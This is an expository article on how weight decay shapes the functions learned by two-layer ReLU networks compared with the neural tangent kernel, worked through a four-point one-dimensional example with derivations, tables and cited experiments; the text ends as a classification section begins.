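# Weight decay in two-layer neural networks and the limits of the neural tangent kernel

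## Two-layer networks, weight decay and the tangent kernel

Weight decay, one of the oldest techniques for training neural networks, shrinks the weights by a small fraction at every training step, so a weight stays large only if updates from the data keep offsetting the shrinkage. According to *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton observed in 1987 that weight decay improved a network's performance on a shape-recognition task by 76%, but theoretical understanding of why it helps is still limited. Part of the difficulty is that weight decay acts on the weights, whereas performance on new data depends on the function the network computes, which is indirectly related to the weights.

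That relation is simplest to study in networks with a single hidden layer. These networks also have a well-developed theory at very large width, the neural tangent kernel, which approximates the network by a linear model on fixed features. The theory predicts much about training, but it accounts poorly for some of the effects of weight decay.

### The network and its training

A two-layer ReLU network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns

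f(x) = Σₖ aₖ ReLU(wₖ·x + bₖ), with k running from 1 to m.

ReLU(z) means max(0, z). Each term of the sum is a neuron, which outputs zero on one side of the boundary wₖ·x + bₖ = 0 and rises linearly on the other. The hidden weights wₖ and the bias bₖ set where the boundary lies and on which side the output is nonzero, and the output weight aₖ scales the result. The width m is the number of neurons. "Two-layer" refers to the two layers of weights, hidden and output. With one-dimensional inputs, f is piecewise linear, and each neuron adds one kink at x = −bₖ/wₖ.

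Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to fit n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). Write θ for all the parameters together and take the squared loss L(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent repeats the step

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a random batch of examples at each step. As η goes to zero the steps merge into a continuous path, gradient flow, which obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) and is easier to analyse.

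Weight decay changes the step to θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ). This is ordinary gradient descent on L(θ) + (λ/2)|θ|², the loss plus an "L2 penalty" on the squared size of the weights. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that weight decay and the L2 penalty are equivalent for plain gradient descent but not for the popular optimiser Adam. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its past gradients, which also rescales the penalty's contribution to the step. Unless stated otherwise, the penalty below is (λ/2) Σₖ (aₖ² + |wₖ|²) and excludes the biases.

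### An explicit penalty with an implicit effect

In the phrase "implicit regularisation by weight decay", "implicit" refers to the penalty's effect on the function f. The penalty is explicit in the objective, but it applies to the weights, and many settings of the weights give the same f with different penalties.

A single neuron with a = 3 and w = 1 computes 3·ReLU(x). Its penalty, leaving out the factor λ, is ½(9 + 1) = 5. Setting a = w = √3 gives the same function with a penalty of ½(3 + 3) = 3, and no other choice of a and w gives a smaller one. In general, multiplying a neuron's w and b by a positive constant and dividing its a by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. The penalty is smallest when |a| and |w| are equal, and it is then |a||w|. The smallest sum of these penalties over all networks that represent f is a measure of the function itself, called the variation norm.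 Minimising a sum of squares over the weights thus amounts to minimising a sum of absolute sizes over neurons, and penalties on absolute sizes tend to favour solutions with few non-zero terms. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, build a general framework on this connection, using tools from signal processing.

Researchers also use "implicit regularisation" to mean an optimiser's tendency to reach certain solutions when the objective has no penalty. The two kinds of regularisation can lead to different solutions. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization* (2026) studies models whose coefficients are products of several trainable factors, much as a neuron's strength is a product of a and w. Gradient methods tend to find sparse solutions for some of these models without any penalty, but the paper argues that sparsity from arbitrary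 starting weights requires explicit weight decay.

The function that minimises the penalised objective may also differ from the one that training reaches. The objective is not convex in the weights, so gradient descent is not generally guaranteed to find the minimum. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) make this point about two-layer ReLU networks in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*: sparse minimisers exist for closely related problems, but this does not show that gradient-based training reaches them. The word "select" can therefore mean either that a function minimises the objective or that training reaches it, and evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second.

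### The tangent kernel

The tangent kernel is a way of following training in terms of the function rather than the weights. The derivation starts by linearising the network around its starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where the gradient ∇f is taken with respect to the parameters. The right-hand side is linear in θ but still nonlinear in x. It is a linear model whose features are the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), one for each parameter.

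The next step asks how the output moves during training. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ). By the chain rule the output at any input x then changes as

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

K is the tangent kernel, the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at two inputs. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at the other. For the vector e of errors on the n training points, the equation becomes de/dt = −Ke, where K is now the n×n matrix of kernel values. This equation is exact for any width, but it is hard to solve because K changes with the weights.

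One neuron shows what K contains. For f(x) = a·ReLU(w·x + b), the derivative with respect to a is ReLU(w·x + b). Where the neuron is active, the derivative with respect to w is a·x and the derivative with respect to b is a; where it is inactive, both are zero. Multiplying the gradients at x and x′ gives

K(x, x′) = ReLU(w·x + b)·ReLU(w·x′ + b) + a²·(x·x′ + 1)·[both inputs active],

where the bracket equals one if the neuron is active at both inputs and zero otherwise. The first term comes from training the output weight and the second from training the hidden weights and the bias. With a = 2, w = 1 and b = −1, the inputs 2 and 3 give 1·2 + 4·(6 + 1) = 30. The inputs 2 and 0 give zero, because the neuron is off at 0, and a training step on one leaves this neuron's output at the other unchanged.

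The last step of the derivation is to argue that K barely changes during training when the network is wide. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, write the network with a factor 1/√m in front of the sum and draw all weights from a standard normal distribution. This "NTK scaling" changes how strongly each weight responds to training, but not which functions the network can represent. The kernel becomes an average of the expression above over m randomly initialized neurons, which approaches a fixed value as m grows. Each neuron's gradient carries a factor 1/√m, so if all m neurons change the output in the same direction, each weight has to move by only about 1/√m to change the output by an amount of order one. At a width of 10,000, that is roughly a hundredth of the weight's initial size, so each neuron's contribution to K stays almost the same, although the small movements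 together are enough to fit the data.

Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the widths of a fully connected network of any depth go to infinity, the kernel at the start of training converges to a deterministic limit and keeps that value throughout training. Their proof that the kernel stays constant assumes an activation function with a bounded second derivative, which ReLU lacks, though they remark that the assumption does not seem strictly necessary. Lai and colleagues proved a result directly for two-layer ReLU networks with biases, which Li, Zhang and colleagues review in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024). With a suitable initialisation and sufficient width, the network's output stays within any chosen tolerance of the kernel's prediction, at all inputs and all training times, with high probability. This theorem covers training without weight decay, which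 would shrink the weights and the kernel along with them.

Experiments agree with the theory. Jacot and colleagues trained ReLU networks of depth four for 200 steps and plotted the tangent kernel before and after training. The kernel grew noticeably at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000.

For a two-layer network the limiting kernel has a closed form. With no biases, standard normal weights and inputs of length one, the formulas in Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, add up to

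K = [2(π − φ)cos φ + sin φ] / 2π,

where φ is the angle between the two inputs. (With ReLU multiplied by √2, another common convention, the kernel doubles; this is the version in *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026).) The value is 1 for identical inputs, about 0.47 at 60 degrees, 0.16 at a right angle and 0 for opposite inputs. Nothing but the angle enters. The data and labels have had no influence on the kernel, and it treats every direction in the input space alike.

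When K is constant, the error equation has the solution e(t) = exp(−Kt)e(0). The component of the error along each eigenvector of K decays at a rate given by the corresponding eigenvalue. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and found 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, with the kernel divided by the number of examples. Training therefore removes the first component, which is nearly a constant function, about 42 times as fast as the second. Stopping early leaves the slow components mostly unfitted, and these are often the noisier ones.

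### Scale matters as well as width

Even a single neuron can keep its tangent kernel nearly fixed during training, although the argument above seems to tie this behaviour to great width. For a single input x = 1, a neuron without bias computes f = a·w as long as w is positive, and its tangent kernel is w² + a². Suppose that both weights start at 10 and the label is 101, one unit above the initial output. The weights need to grow only to about 10.05, and the kernel goes from 200 to 202, so the neuron trains like a linear model. If both weights start at 0.1, the same increase of one unit takes them to about 1.005. The kernel then grows about a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2.02, and a linear model no longer describes the training.

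Chizat and colleagues turned this observation into a general criterion. They call training "lazy" when the path of the full model stays close to the path of its linearisation until training stops. For the squared loss a sufficient condition is that

κ = (initial error) × |D²f| / |Df|²

is much smaller than one, where Df is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights and D²f the second derivative. The quantity compares how quickly the features change with how strongly the outputs respond. If one multiplies the model's output by a factor α, the second derivative grows by α and the squared first derivative by α², so κ falls as 1/α, provided that the initial error stays bounded. With zero output at the start, over any fixed training time, the weights then move by an amount of order 1/α, and the gap between the model's output and the linearised model's output is also of order 1/α.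 Enlarging the initial weights has the same effect, because multiplying every weight of a two-layer ReLU network by c multiplies its output by c².

For a two-layer network of width m with a factor α(m) in front of the sum, Chizat and colleagues bound the expected κ by a term of order 1/√m plus a term of order 1/(m·α(m)). With the NTK choice α(m) = 1/√m, both terms vanish as m grows, so wide networks become lazy. With α(m) = 1/m, the second term does not vanish, and the network converges instead to the nonlinear mean-field limit, in which the neurons keep moving however many there are. Chizat and colleagues assume smooth models in their theory and test ReLU networks by experiment.

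In one of those experiments, a teacher network with three neurons supplied the labels, and a student network with 50 neurons learned from 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions. The student's neurons came in pairs with opposite output weights, a common way to make the initial output exactly zero. Test error rose with the size of the initial weights and levelled off at the error of the linearised model. The plot also included the lowest test error reached during training, to check whether early stopping would have helped the runs with large initial weights. Another experiment varied the width m. With the factor 1/√m, the student generalised poorly as it grew wider, while with 1/m its test error stayed close to zero. Because the teacher was a small network, the task favoured a student whose neurons can move, so the size of the gap may differ on other problems.

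Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, uses scaling estimates on a three-layer linear network to argue that stable training of wide networks leaves one free choice, the size of the updates to the hidden activations. With small updates the network behaves like its linearised model, and with the largest stable updates its features change substantially. A wide network can make these largest updates only if its outputs start out small. *Get rich quick* (2024) shows that in nonlinear networks an imbalance in scale between the layers can push training towards either the lazy or the rich regime, even when the overall scale is small. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) treats learning rate, initialisation scale and width as jointly deciding the regime.

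In the kernel regime, or lazy regime, the tangent kernel barely changes during training, so the network behaves as a linear model on fixed features. In feature learning, the hidden weights, and with them the tangent kernel, change substantially in response to the data. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that a looser definition, which counts anything outside the lazy regime as feature learning, leaves open whether the new features are useful. A stricter definition requires the kernel to become better aligned with the labels over training. The difference matters for weight decay because halving every weight of a two-layer network divides the tangent kernel by four but does not change its shape or its alignment with the labels.

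### Regression with a fixed kernel

A network in the kernel regime behaves like a kernel method, a much older kind of statistical model. Every kernel comes with a space of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and a measure of their size, called the RKHS norm or kernel norm. For the linearised network, the kernel norm of a function f is the shortest distance the weights must travel from their starting point to add f to the initial output. If f has coefficient cⱼ on an eigenfunction with eigenvalue μⱼ, its squared kernel norm is Σⱼ cⱼ²/μⱼ, so for coefficients of a given size, the norm is larger when the eigenvalues are smaller.

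Kernel ridge regression minimises ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖f‖², with the kernel norm in the penalty. The solution is

f(x) = K(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹y,

where K(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs, y lists the labels and I is the identity matrix. Of each component of the labels the method keeps the fraction μ/(μ + λ). With the three MNIST eigenvalues above and a penalty of 0.001 on the same scale, it keeps 98% of the first component, 52% of the second and 44% of the third. As λ goes to zero the method fits the data exactly with the smallest possible kernel norm. Jacot and colleagues showed that an infinitely wide network trained to convergence on the squared loss gives this same function on average over random initialisations. Stopping gradient flow early has much the same effect as a penalty, and Li and colleagues note that training time t plays roughly the role of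 1/λ.

Weight decay pulls a network's weights to zero, whereas the ridge penalty in kernel regression corresponds to pulling them back to their initial values, as *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions* (2020) notes. A wide network with weight decay therefore does not simply perform kernel ridge regression. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, deliberately penalised the distance from initialisation, which allowed them to use the tangent kernel to prove a generalisation guarantee, independent of network size, for training with wrong labels. This kind of analysis breaks down with standard weight decay, as Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) stress in *Regularization Matters*.

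The two are nonetheless close for a while. Xu and colleagues derive the error equation for a two-layer ReLU network with decay on all its parameters, biases included. With the loss used here it reads

de/dt = −(K + 2λI)e − 2λy.

If K stayed fixed, the errors would converge to −2λ(K + 2λI)⁻¹y, the same errors that kernel ridge regression with a penalty of 2λ leaves on the training points. The factor of two arises because decay shrinks both layers and the output is their product. But decay also keeps changing the weights that determine K, so the assumption of a fixed kernel becomes doubtful over a long enough time.

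A fixed kernel is still a flexible method, able to fit any labels on distinct inputs as long as the kernel matrix is invertible. Li and colleagues review results showing that, for target functions inside the kernel's space, it learns at the best rate any method can guarantee. However, *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) finds that the space of the two-layer ReLU kernel without biases excludes certain functions, though adding a bias may fix this. It also finds that training both layers gives a larger space than training only the output layer.

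The more serious limit is that a fixed kernel cannot adapt its features to the labels. In the ridge formula, the prediction at x is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weighting depends on the inputs and on λ but not on the labels. Suppose that the inputs have a hundred coordinates and the labels depend only on the first. A fixed kernel combines the labels exactly as it would if they depended only on the second, or on all hundred. More data improve the estimate but do not change the features. A network outside the kernel regime can turn its neurons towards the first coordinate, and weight decay encourages this because a function built from a few well-placed neurons needs only a small sum of squared weights. Whether training does this depends on the data, the scale of the initial weights and the training time.

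Any concrete learning problem therefore raises two questions. Which function does weight decay select? And does a fixed kernel select the same one?

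## Fitting points on a line

When the input is a single number, both questions have almost complete answers, and one can check them by hand on a small example. Take four data points: (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The straight segments that join them have slopes 0, 1 and 2. A two-layer ReLU network can fit the points with two neurons, as

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2),

which joins the dots. It can also fit them with one neuron, f(x) = 2 ReLU(x − 1.5), which stays at zero up to 1.5 and then rises with slope 2. The functions differ only between 1 and 2. At x = 1.5 the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 0. If weight decay simply favoured few neurons it would select the second function, but under the usual penalty, which excludes the biases, the two tie.

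### From squared weights to absolute values

Rescaling a neuron leaves f unchanged, and the neuron's penalty is smallest when |a| and |w| are equal. The identity

½(a² + |w|²) = |a||w| + ½(|a| − |w|)²

shows why, since rescaling changes only the last term. At any minimum of the penalised objective every neuron is therefore balanced and costs |a||w|.

Because only the product matters, one can use the rescaling differently and set |w| = 1 for every neuron, which leaves a cost of |a|. Training with weight decay then has the same minimum value as the problem

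minimise ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ Σₖ |aₖ|

over the output weights, the biases and hidden weights of length one. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, prove the equivalence for networks with unpenalised biases, extending an earlier argument by Neyshabur and colleagues. A penalty on absolute values is called an L1 penalty. It is the one used in the Lasso, a standard regression method that sets many coefficients exactly to zero. The difference is that the Lasso chooses from a finite list of features, whereas here every direction and every bias supplies a candidate.

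Replacing a neuron with a = 2 and |w| = 1 by ten copies with a = 0.2 leaves the function and the sum of |a| unchanged but reduces the sum of a² from 4 to 0.4. A squared penalty on the output weights alone therefore favors spreading a function over many neurons, while weight decay on both layers does not. This difference explains much of the contrast with the kernel.

### The cost of a function of one variable

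For functions of one input, Savarese and colleagues found an exact formula for the variation norm, the smallest Σ|aₖ||wₖ| with which a network can represent f or approximate it as closely as one likes:

cost(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

For a piecewise linear function, f″ is zero except for a spike at each kink, so the integral is the sum of the absolute changes in slope. The second quantity adds the slopes at the far left and the far right. A constant adds almost nothing to the weight penalty, even in a network without an output bias, because a neuron with w = 0, a very small a and a very large b can produce it.

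To prove that the formula is a lower bound on the cost, we use the fact that with |w| = 1 every neuron is either right-facing, ReLU(x − t), or left-facing, ReLU(t − x). Let r(t) and l(t) be the total output weights of the right-facing and left-facing neurons with their kink at t. Both kinds of neuron raise the slope of f by their output weight as x passes t, so f″ = r + l. The cost is the total of |r| + |l|, so it is at least ∫|f″|. Far to the right, only the right-facing neurons are active, so the slope is the total of r. Far to the left, only the left-facing neurons are active, so the slope is minus the total of l. The two end slopes therefore add up to the total of r − l, which also cannot exceed the cost.

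A network can attain the bound. The function f determines r + l = f″ at every point, but it determines only the integral of the difference q = r − l. The cost at each point is |r| + |l|, which equals the larger of |f″| and |q|. If the required integral of q is at most ∫|f″| in absolute value, we can choose q so that |q| ≤ |f″| everywhere, and the total cost is ∫|f″|. Otherwise, we can choose q with a single sign and |q| ≥ |f″| everywhere, and the total cost is the absolute value of the required integral.

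The penalty is 1 for ReLU(x) and 2 for |x|. The straight line f(x) = x has no kinks, but its penalty is also 2 because the network has to represent it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Many papers add an unpenalised linear term, called a skip connection, which gives straight lines zero penalty and reduces the penalty for other functions to ∫|f″|. The formula is more complicated for functions of several inputs.

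### Which functions tie

Any function that fits the four points has average slope 0 between x = 0 and x = 1 and average slope 2 between x = 2 and x = 3. Its slope must therefore increase by at least 2, so the smallest possible total slope change is 2. The two-neuron function reaches this minimum with two slope changes of 1, and the one-neuron function reaches it with one slope change of 2.

Many other functions through the points also have ∫|f″| = 2. A function through the points has this value exactly when its slope is 0 up to x = 1, is 2 from x = 2 onwards, and never decreases in between. The kinks can lie anywhere between 1 and 2 as long as the slope changes are positive, add up to 2, and have an average position of 1.5, weighted by the size of each change. One example is the smooth curve that follows the parabola (x − 1)² between 1 and 2 and continues as a straight line on each side.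 Representing this curve exactly takes infinitely many neurons, but it has the same weight decay penalty as the single-neuron function.

Savarese and colleagues prove that, for any data set, the linear spline, which joins the dots with straight lines, has minimal cost if its slopes beyond the first and last points are suitable. As above, this is because the slope of any fit has to pass through the slope of each segment in turn. Which other functions have the same cost depends on how the data bend. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) gives a complete geometric description of the minimal functions for a network with a free linear term, in the limit of very small weight decay. The data bend up at a point if the segment slope increases there, and down if it decreases. If the data bend in opposite directions at two neighbouring points, every minimal function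 is a straight line between them. If they bend up at both, the function can be any suitable convex curve there, and if they bend down at both, any suitable concave one. Points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 with heights 0, 1, 0 and 1 bend first down and then up, so only the linear spline has the minimal cost of 4. The running example has a tie because its four points bend up at both 1 and 2.

Hanin also proves that when the labels come from a function with bounded slope, every minimal function has an error within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee. By this standard, at least, it hardly matters which one a network learns.

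A larger λ changes the fitted values but still leaves many functions tied for the minimum. Suppose a function equals 1 + p at x = 2 and 3 − q at x = 3. Its final slope is then 2 − p − q, so the weight decay penalty is λ(2 − p − q), and the loss is ½(p² + q²). Their sum is smallest when p = q = λ. With λ = 0.1, the fitted values are 0, 0, 1.1 and 2.9, the final slope is 1.8, and the average position of the kinks is about 1.39. Weight decay determines how much the function bends in total and roughly where, but not how many neurons produce the bend.

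*Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data* (2020) gives an algorithm that finds a minimal function with as few kinks as possible by treating each ambiguous stretch of the data in turn. Another option is to change the penalty. Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, study the sum of (|aₖ||wₖ|)ᵖ with p between 0 and 1. With p = ½, the penalty on the four points is √2 ≈ 1.41 for the single neuron and 2 for the two-neuron spline, because an exponent below one penalises a single large slope change less than the same change split in two. For n points, they prove that every minimiser has at most n − 2 neurons besides an unpenalised straight line, and that it still has the smallest possible variation norm. When p is small enough, it also has the fewest neurons of any fit. Ordinary weight decay corresponds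 to p = 1, where splitting a slope change leaves the penalty unchanged. Extra layers can lower the exponent. Savarese and colleagues find that weight decay on many parallel ReLU networks of depth L gives a similar penalty with exponent 2/L, which is ⅔ for three layers.

### Why finite width is enough

The variation norm allows networks of any width, but an ordinary network with slightly more neurons than data points can reach the same minimum. If a network with hidden weights of length one has more than n active neurons, each neuron produces a list of n numbers on the n training inputs, and more than n such lists are always linearly dependent. One can therefore shift the output weights aₖ along some line without changing any fitted value. Until one of the weights changes sign, Σ|aₖ| varies linearly along this line, so it does not increase in at least one of the two directions. Moving in that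 direction until an output weight reaches zero removes a neuron, and repeating this leaves at most n neurons without increasing Σ|aₖ|. Savarese and colleagues, who also count a unit for the constant term, state the bound as n + 1. Any global minimum of a network at least that wide also minimises the loss plus λ times the variation norm, so the formula applies exactly to networks of realistic size.

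The penalised problem is convex in f but not in the weights. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) rewrites it as a finite convex programme for networks without separate biases. It groups neurons by activation pattern, the set of training inputs on which a neuron is active. Within one pattern, a neuron's outputs on the training set are linear in its weights. The programme has two weight vectors for each pattern, one for neurons with positive output weights and one for those with negative output weights. It minimises the squared loss plus a penalty on the lengths of these vectors, subject to linear constraints that keep each vector within its pattern. Its minimum equals that of the original problem if the network is wide enough, and n + 1 neurons are always enough. Each non-zero vector v gives one neuron of an optimal network, with hidden weights v/√|v| and output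 weight ±√|v|. The programme can be too large to solve because it includes every pattern. The four points on a line allow only eight patterns when a column of ones is added to the inputs to supply a bias, which is then penalised too. A hundred inputs spanning ten dimensions can allow almost four trillion. The solving time is polynomial in n for inputs of fixed dimension, but it grows exponentially with the dimension. *A Library of Mirrors* (2024) extends the approach to deeper networks on low-dimensional data by recasting them as Lasso problems. For three-layer networks, some of the features involve reflections of data points, of the form xᵢ + xⱼ − xₖ.

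### Penalising the biases

Including the biases in the penalty breaks the tie in favor of the single neuron. Rescaling then gives each neuron a penalty of |a|√(w² + b²). A neuron with |w| = 1 and its kink at t has |b| = |t|, so a slope change at t adds √(1 + t²) times its size to the penalty. On the four points, the penalty is √2 + √5 ≈ 3.65 for the two-neuron spline and 2√3.25 ≈ 3.61 for the single neuron.

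The single neuron also has a smaller total than all the other functions that previously tied. Their slope changes add up to 2 and have an average position of 1.5. Since √(1 + t²) is a strictly convex function of t, Jensen's inequality implies that the total is smallest when all the slope changes are at that average position. The curve with the parabola in the middle has a total of 3.62, between those of the other two.

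*Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2023) proves the general version for networks with a free linear term. The penalty on a function f becomes ∫√(1 + x²)|f″(x)| dx, and exactly one function through the data minimises it. The proof first shows that one kink between neighbouring data points is enough. The slopes on either side then fix where the kink lies, so the problem reduces to choosing one slope per data point, which the paper treats as a dynamic programme. The minimiser also has the fewest kinks of any fit, provided that no six or more consecutive points all bend the same way. Data from a piecewise linear function can satisfy this condition, but data from a parabola violate it once there are six points, and the paper gives a counterexample where the minimiser is not the sparsest fit. For classification with one input, the corresponding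 result needs no condition on the data.

The preference for few neurons is weak in the running example. The penalties differ by 0.045 before weight decay multiplies them by λ, so with λ = 10⁻³ the objective changes by only about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. The gap also depends on the position of the data relative to zero, because √(1 + t²) is almost a straight line for large t. Adding 10 to every input shrinks the gap between the penalties to about 0.0002. Penalising the biases therefore determines which function is the minimiser, but it may push an optimiser towards that function only weakly.

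### A fixed hidden layer gives smooth curves

The simplest kernel counterpart of this problem freezes the hidden layer at its random starting values and trains only the output weights, with a ridge penalty on Σaₖ². Suppose that the hidden weights have length one and that the kinks lie along the line with density g(t), so that a short stretch dt contains about m·g(t)·dt of them. To give f the curvature f″(t), the neurons near t can share the work, each with output weight f″(t)/(m·g(t)). The sum of their squares is then

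Σ aₖ² ≈ (1/m) ∫ f″(t)²/g(t) dt.

Squaring the curvature makes the penalty larger for sharp bends than for gradual ones. Suppose the slope rises steadily by 2 over a stretch of length h. The curvature there is 2/h, so ∫|f″| is 2 for every h, but ∫(f″)² is 4/h. The squared penalty is 4 when h = 1 and 400 when h = 0.01, and grows without limit as the bend sharpens into a kink. A finite network with frozen neurons can still produce a kink, but only by placing a large output weight on a few neurons, and in the limit of infinite width the penalty for a kink is infinite.

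When the density g is constant, the function through the data with the smallest ∫(f″)² is the natural cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. On the four points, its second derivative rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 1, stays there until x = 2, and returns to 0 at x = 3. The curve dips to about −0.08 between the first two points, although both labels are zero, and near the end its slope exceeds 2, the slope of the line through the last two points. The table compares its penalties with those of three functions that ordinary weight decay penalizes equally.

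| Function through the four points | Cost with free biases | Cost with penalised biases | ∫(f″)² | Value at x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) | 2 | 3.65 | infinite | 0.5 |
| 2 ReLU(x − 1.5) | 2 | 3.61 | infinite | 0 |
| (x − 1)² between 1 and 2, straight elsewhere | 2 | 3.62 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Natural cubic spline | 2.4 | at least 4.43 | 2.4 | 0.35 |

*How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function* (Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte, 2019) makes the argument rigorous by proving that, as the width grows, a network with a random hidden layer and ridge-penalised output weights converges to a smoothing spline, a curve that balances accuracy on the data against a weighted version of ∫(f″)². The weighting depends on how many kinks fall at each position and on the typical size of the hidden weights there. The end conditions also differ from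 those of a classical spline, because the network can produce a constant only by using penalised output weights. If all the labels equal one, the fitted function curves into a U outside the data, whereas weight decay on both layers with unpenalised biases would give a flat line.

A network that trains both layers can behave in nearly the same way. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, Jin and Montúfar (2020) analyse gradient descent without a penalty, starting from output weights much smaller than the hidden weights. They first subtract a suitable straight line from the labels. The trained function of a network of width m then lies within order 1/√m of the function that fits the data with the smallest weighted ∫(g″)², where g is that function's difference from the initial one. If the starting weights and biases are uniformly distributed, the weighting is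 constant over the data and the result is a natural cubic spline. If they are standard normal, the weighting grows as (1 + x²)², so the same squared curvature counts 25 times as much at x = 2 as at x = 0. The kernel solution therefore depends on the distribution of the starting weights, but the variation norm does not.

The regimes differ in how much the kinks move during training. According to *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020), the kinks barely move in the kernel regime, but the change in slope at each one adjusts a great deal, which spreads the curvature widely. At intermediate initialisation scales, the kinks gather near the data points and the fit comes close to the linear spline. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager and colleagues, 2019) attributes the difference to the relative sizes of the two layers' weights at initialisation.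 If the hidden weights are much larger than the output weights, only the output weights change appreciably and the result is a cubic spline. If the output weights are much larger, the neurons move and their kinks collect at data points.

The cubic splines in these results arise only when the output weights do most of the learning. In the NTK scaling, both layers start at comparable sizes, and the tangent kernel has a second term from the hidden weights and biases. Changing a bias changes the output by a step function, and building f from steps spread along the line gives a penalty on (f′)² instead of (f″)². This penalty is finite for a function with a corner. The fitted function can have corners, but for normally distributed starting weights they can lie only at training inputs, because the fit without a penalty on the weights is a weighted sum of the kernel functions K(x, xᵢ), each smooth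 except at xᵢ. The kernel of an infinitely wide network therefore still cannot produce 2 ReLU(x − 1.5), whose corner falls between two inputs.

Networks with fixed ReLU features are also slow to train. *ReLUs Are Sufficient for Learning Implicit Neural Representations* (Shenouda, Zhou and Nowak, 2024) cites a theorem that the condition number of evenly spaced ReLU features grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of neurons. The condition number is the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates at which gradient descent fits different components of the target. Ten times as many neurons make it roughly a thousand times larger, so a wide network with frozen features may stop well short of the spline it would eventually fit.

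### Trained networks

The theorems about weight decay describe global minimisers, which training may not reach. It did reach them in some small experiments by Savarese and colleagues, who trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on ten points, using the squared loss and λ = 10⁻⁵. Both networks reached 4.35, the smallest possible cost of a function through these points. They learned different functions, because over one stretch of the line the slope can change gradually or abruptly at the same cost. Networks with two, three and four hidden layers, trained on the same points, also learned functions of minimal cost. This is good evidence that training can find different functions with the same minimal cost, but it comes from a single data set, and Savarese and colleagues call the result for deeper networks anecdotal. Pilanci and Ergen report cases in which ordinary training ended at a worse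 objective value than their convex programme.

Boursier and Flammarion tested the effect of penalizing the biases, using 200 neurons and λ = 10⁻³. When the penalty included the biases, the trained function had two kinks, the smallest number that could fit the data. When it did not, the kinks were scattered along the line, one bend looked almost smooth, and there was an extra kink at zero. With small starting weights, both versions gave sparse functions. They attribute this to gradient descent, which treats biases and weights alike and so tends to keep both small even when the explicit penalty excludes the biases. This may explain why practitioners often see little difference between the two penalties.

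A gap in the data makes the effect of the starting weights easier to see. In *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra*, Park, Pelakh and Wojtowytsch (2023) trained networks of 200 neurons to fit |x| at 15 evenly spaced points between 1 and 2 and their mirror images, leaving a gap between −1 and 1. They compared four optimisers, three initialisation scales and three strengths of weight decay. Every convex function that fits these points with slopes −1 and 1 on the two sides has the minimum norm, 2. These functions range from |x|, which has a sharp corner at zero, to max(|x|, 1), which is flat across the gap.

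With small starting weights and no weight decay, the networks came close to |x|, the sparsest solution. Larger starting weights and stronger decay moved the result towards the flat-bottomed function. At the largest scale without decay, the fit was often not convex, so its weight norm was larger than necessary. Adding decay restored a convex shape but fitted the data slightly less well. The choice of optimiser mattered much less than the initialisation and the decay.

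The parabola (x² + 1)/2 joins the two sides of the gap smoothly and has the smallest ∫(f″)² of all curves that do so. It is also convex, and its variation norm is 2. A trained network that rounds off the corner may therefore be in the kernel regime or at a global minimum of the weight decay objective, and the shape of the curve alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

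## Classification when only two coordinates matter

With one input coordinate, weight decay and a fixed kernel differ mostly in the shape of the curve between data points. With many, they can also differ in how much data they need. Wei and colleagues proved this with a classification problem in which two coordinates determine the label and the rest are noise.

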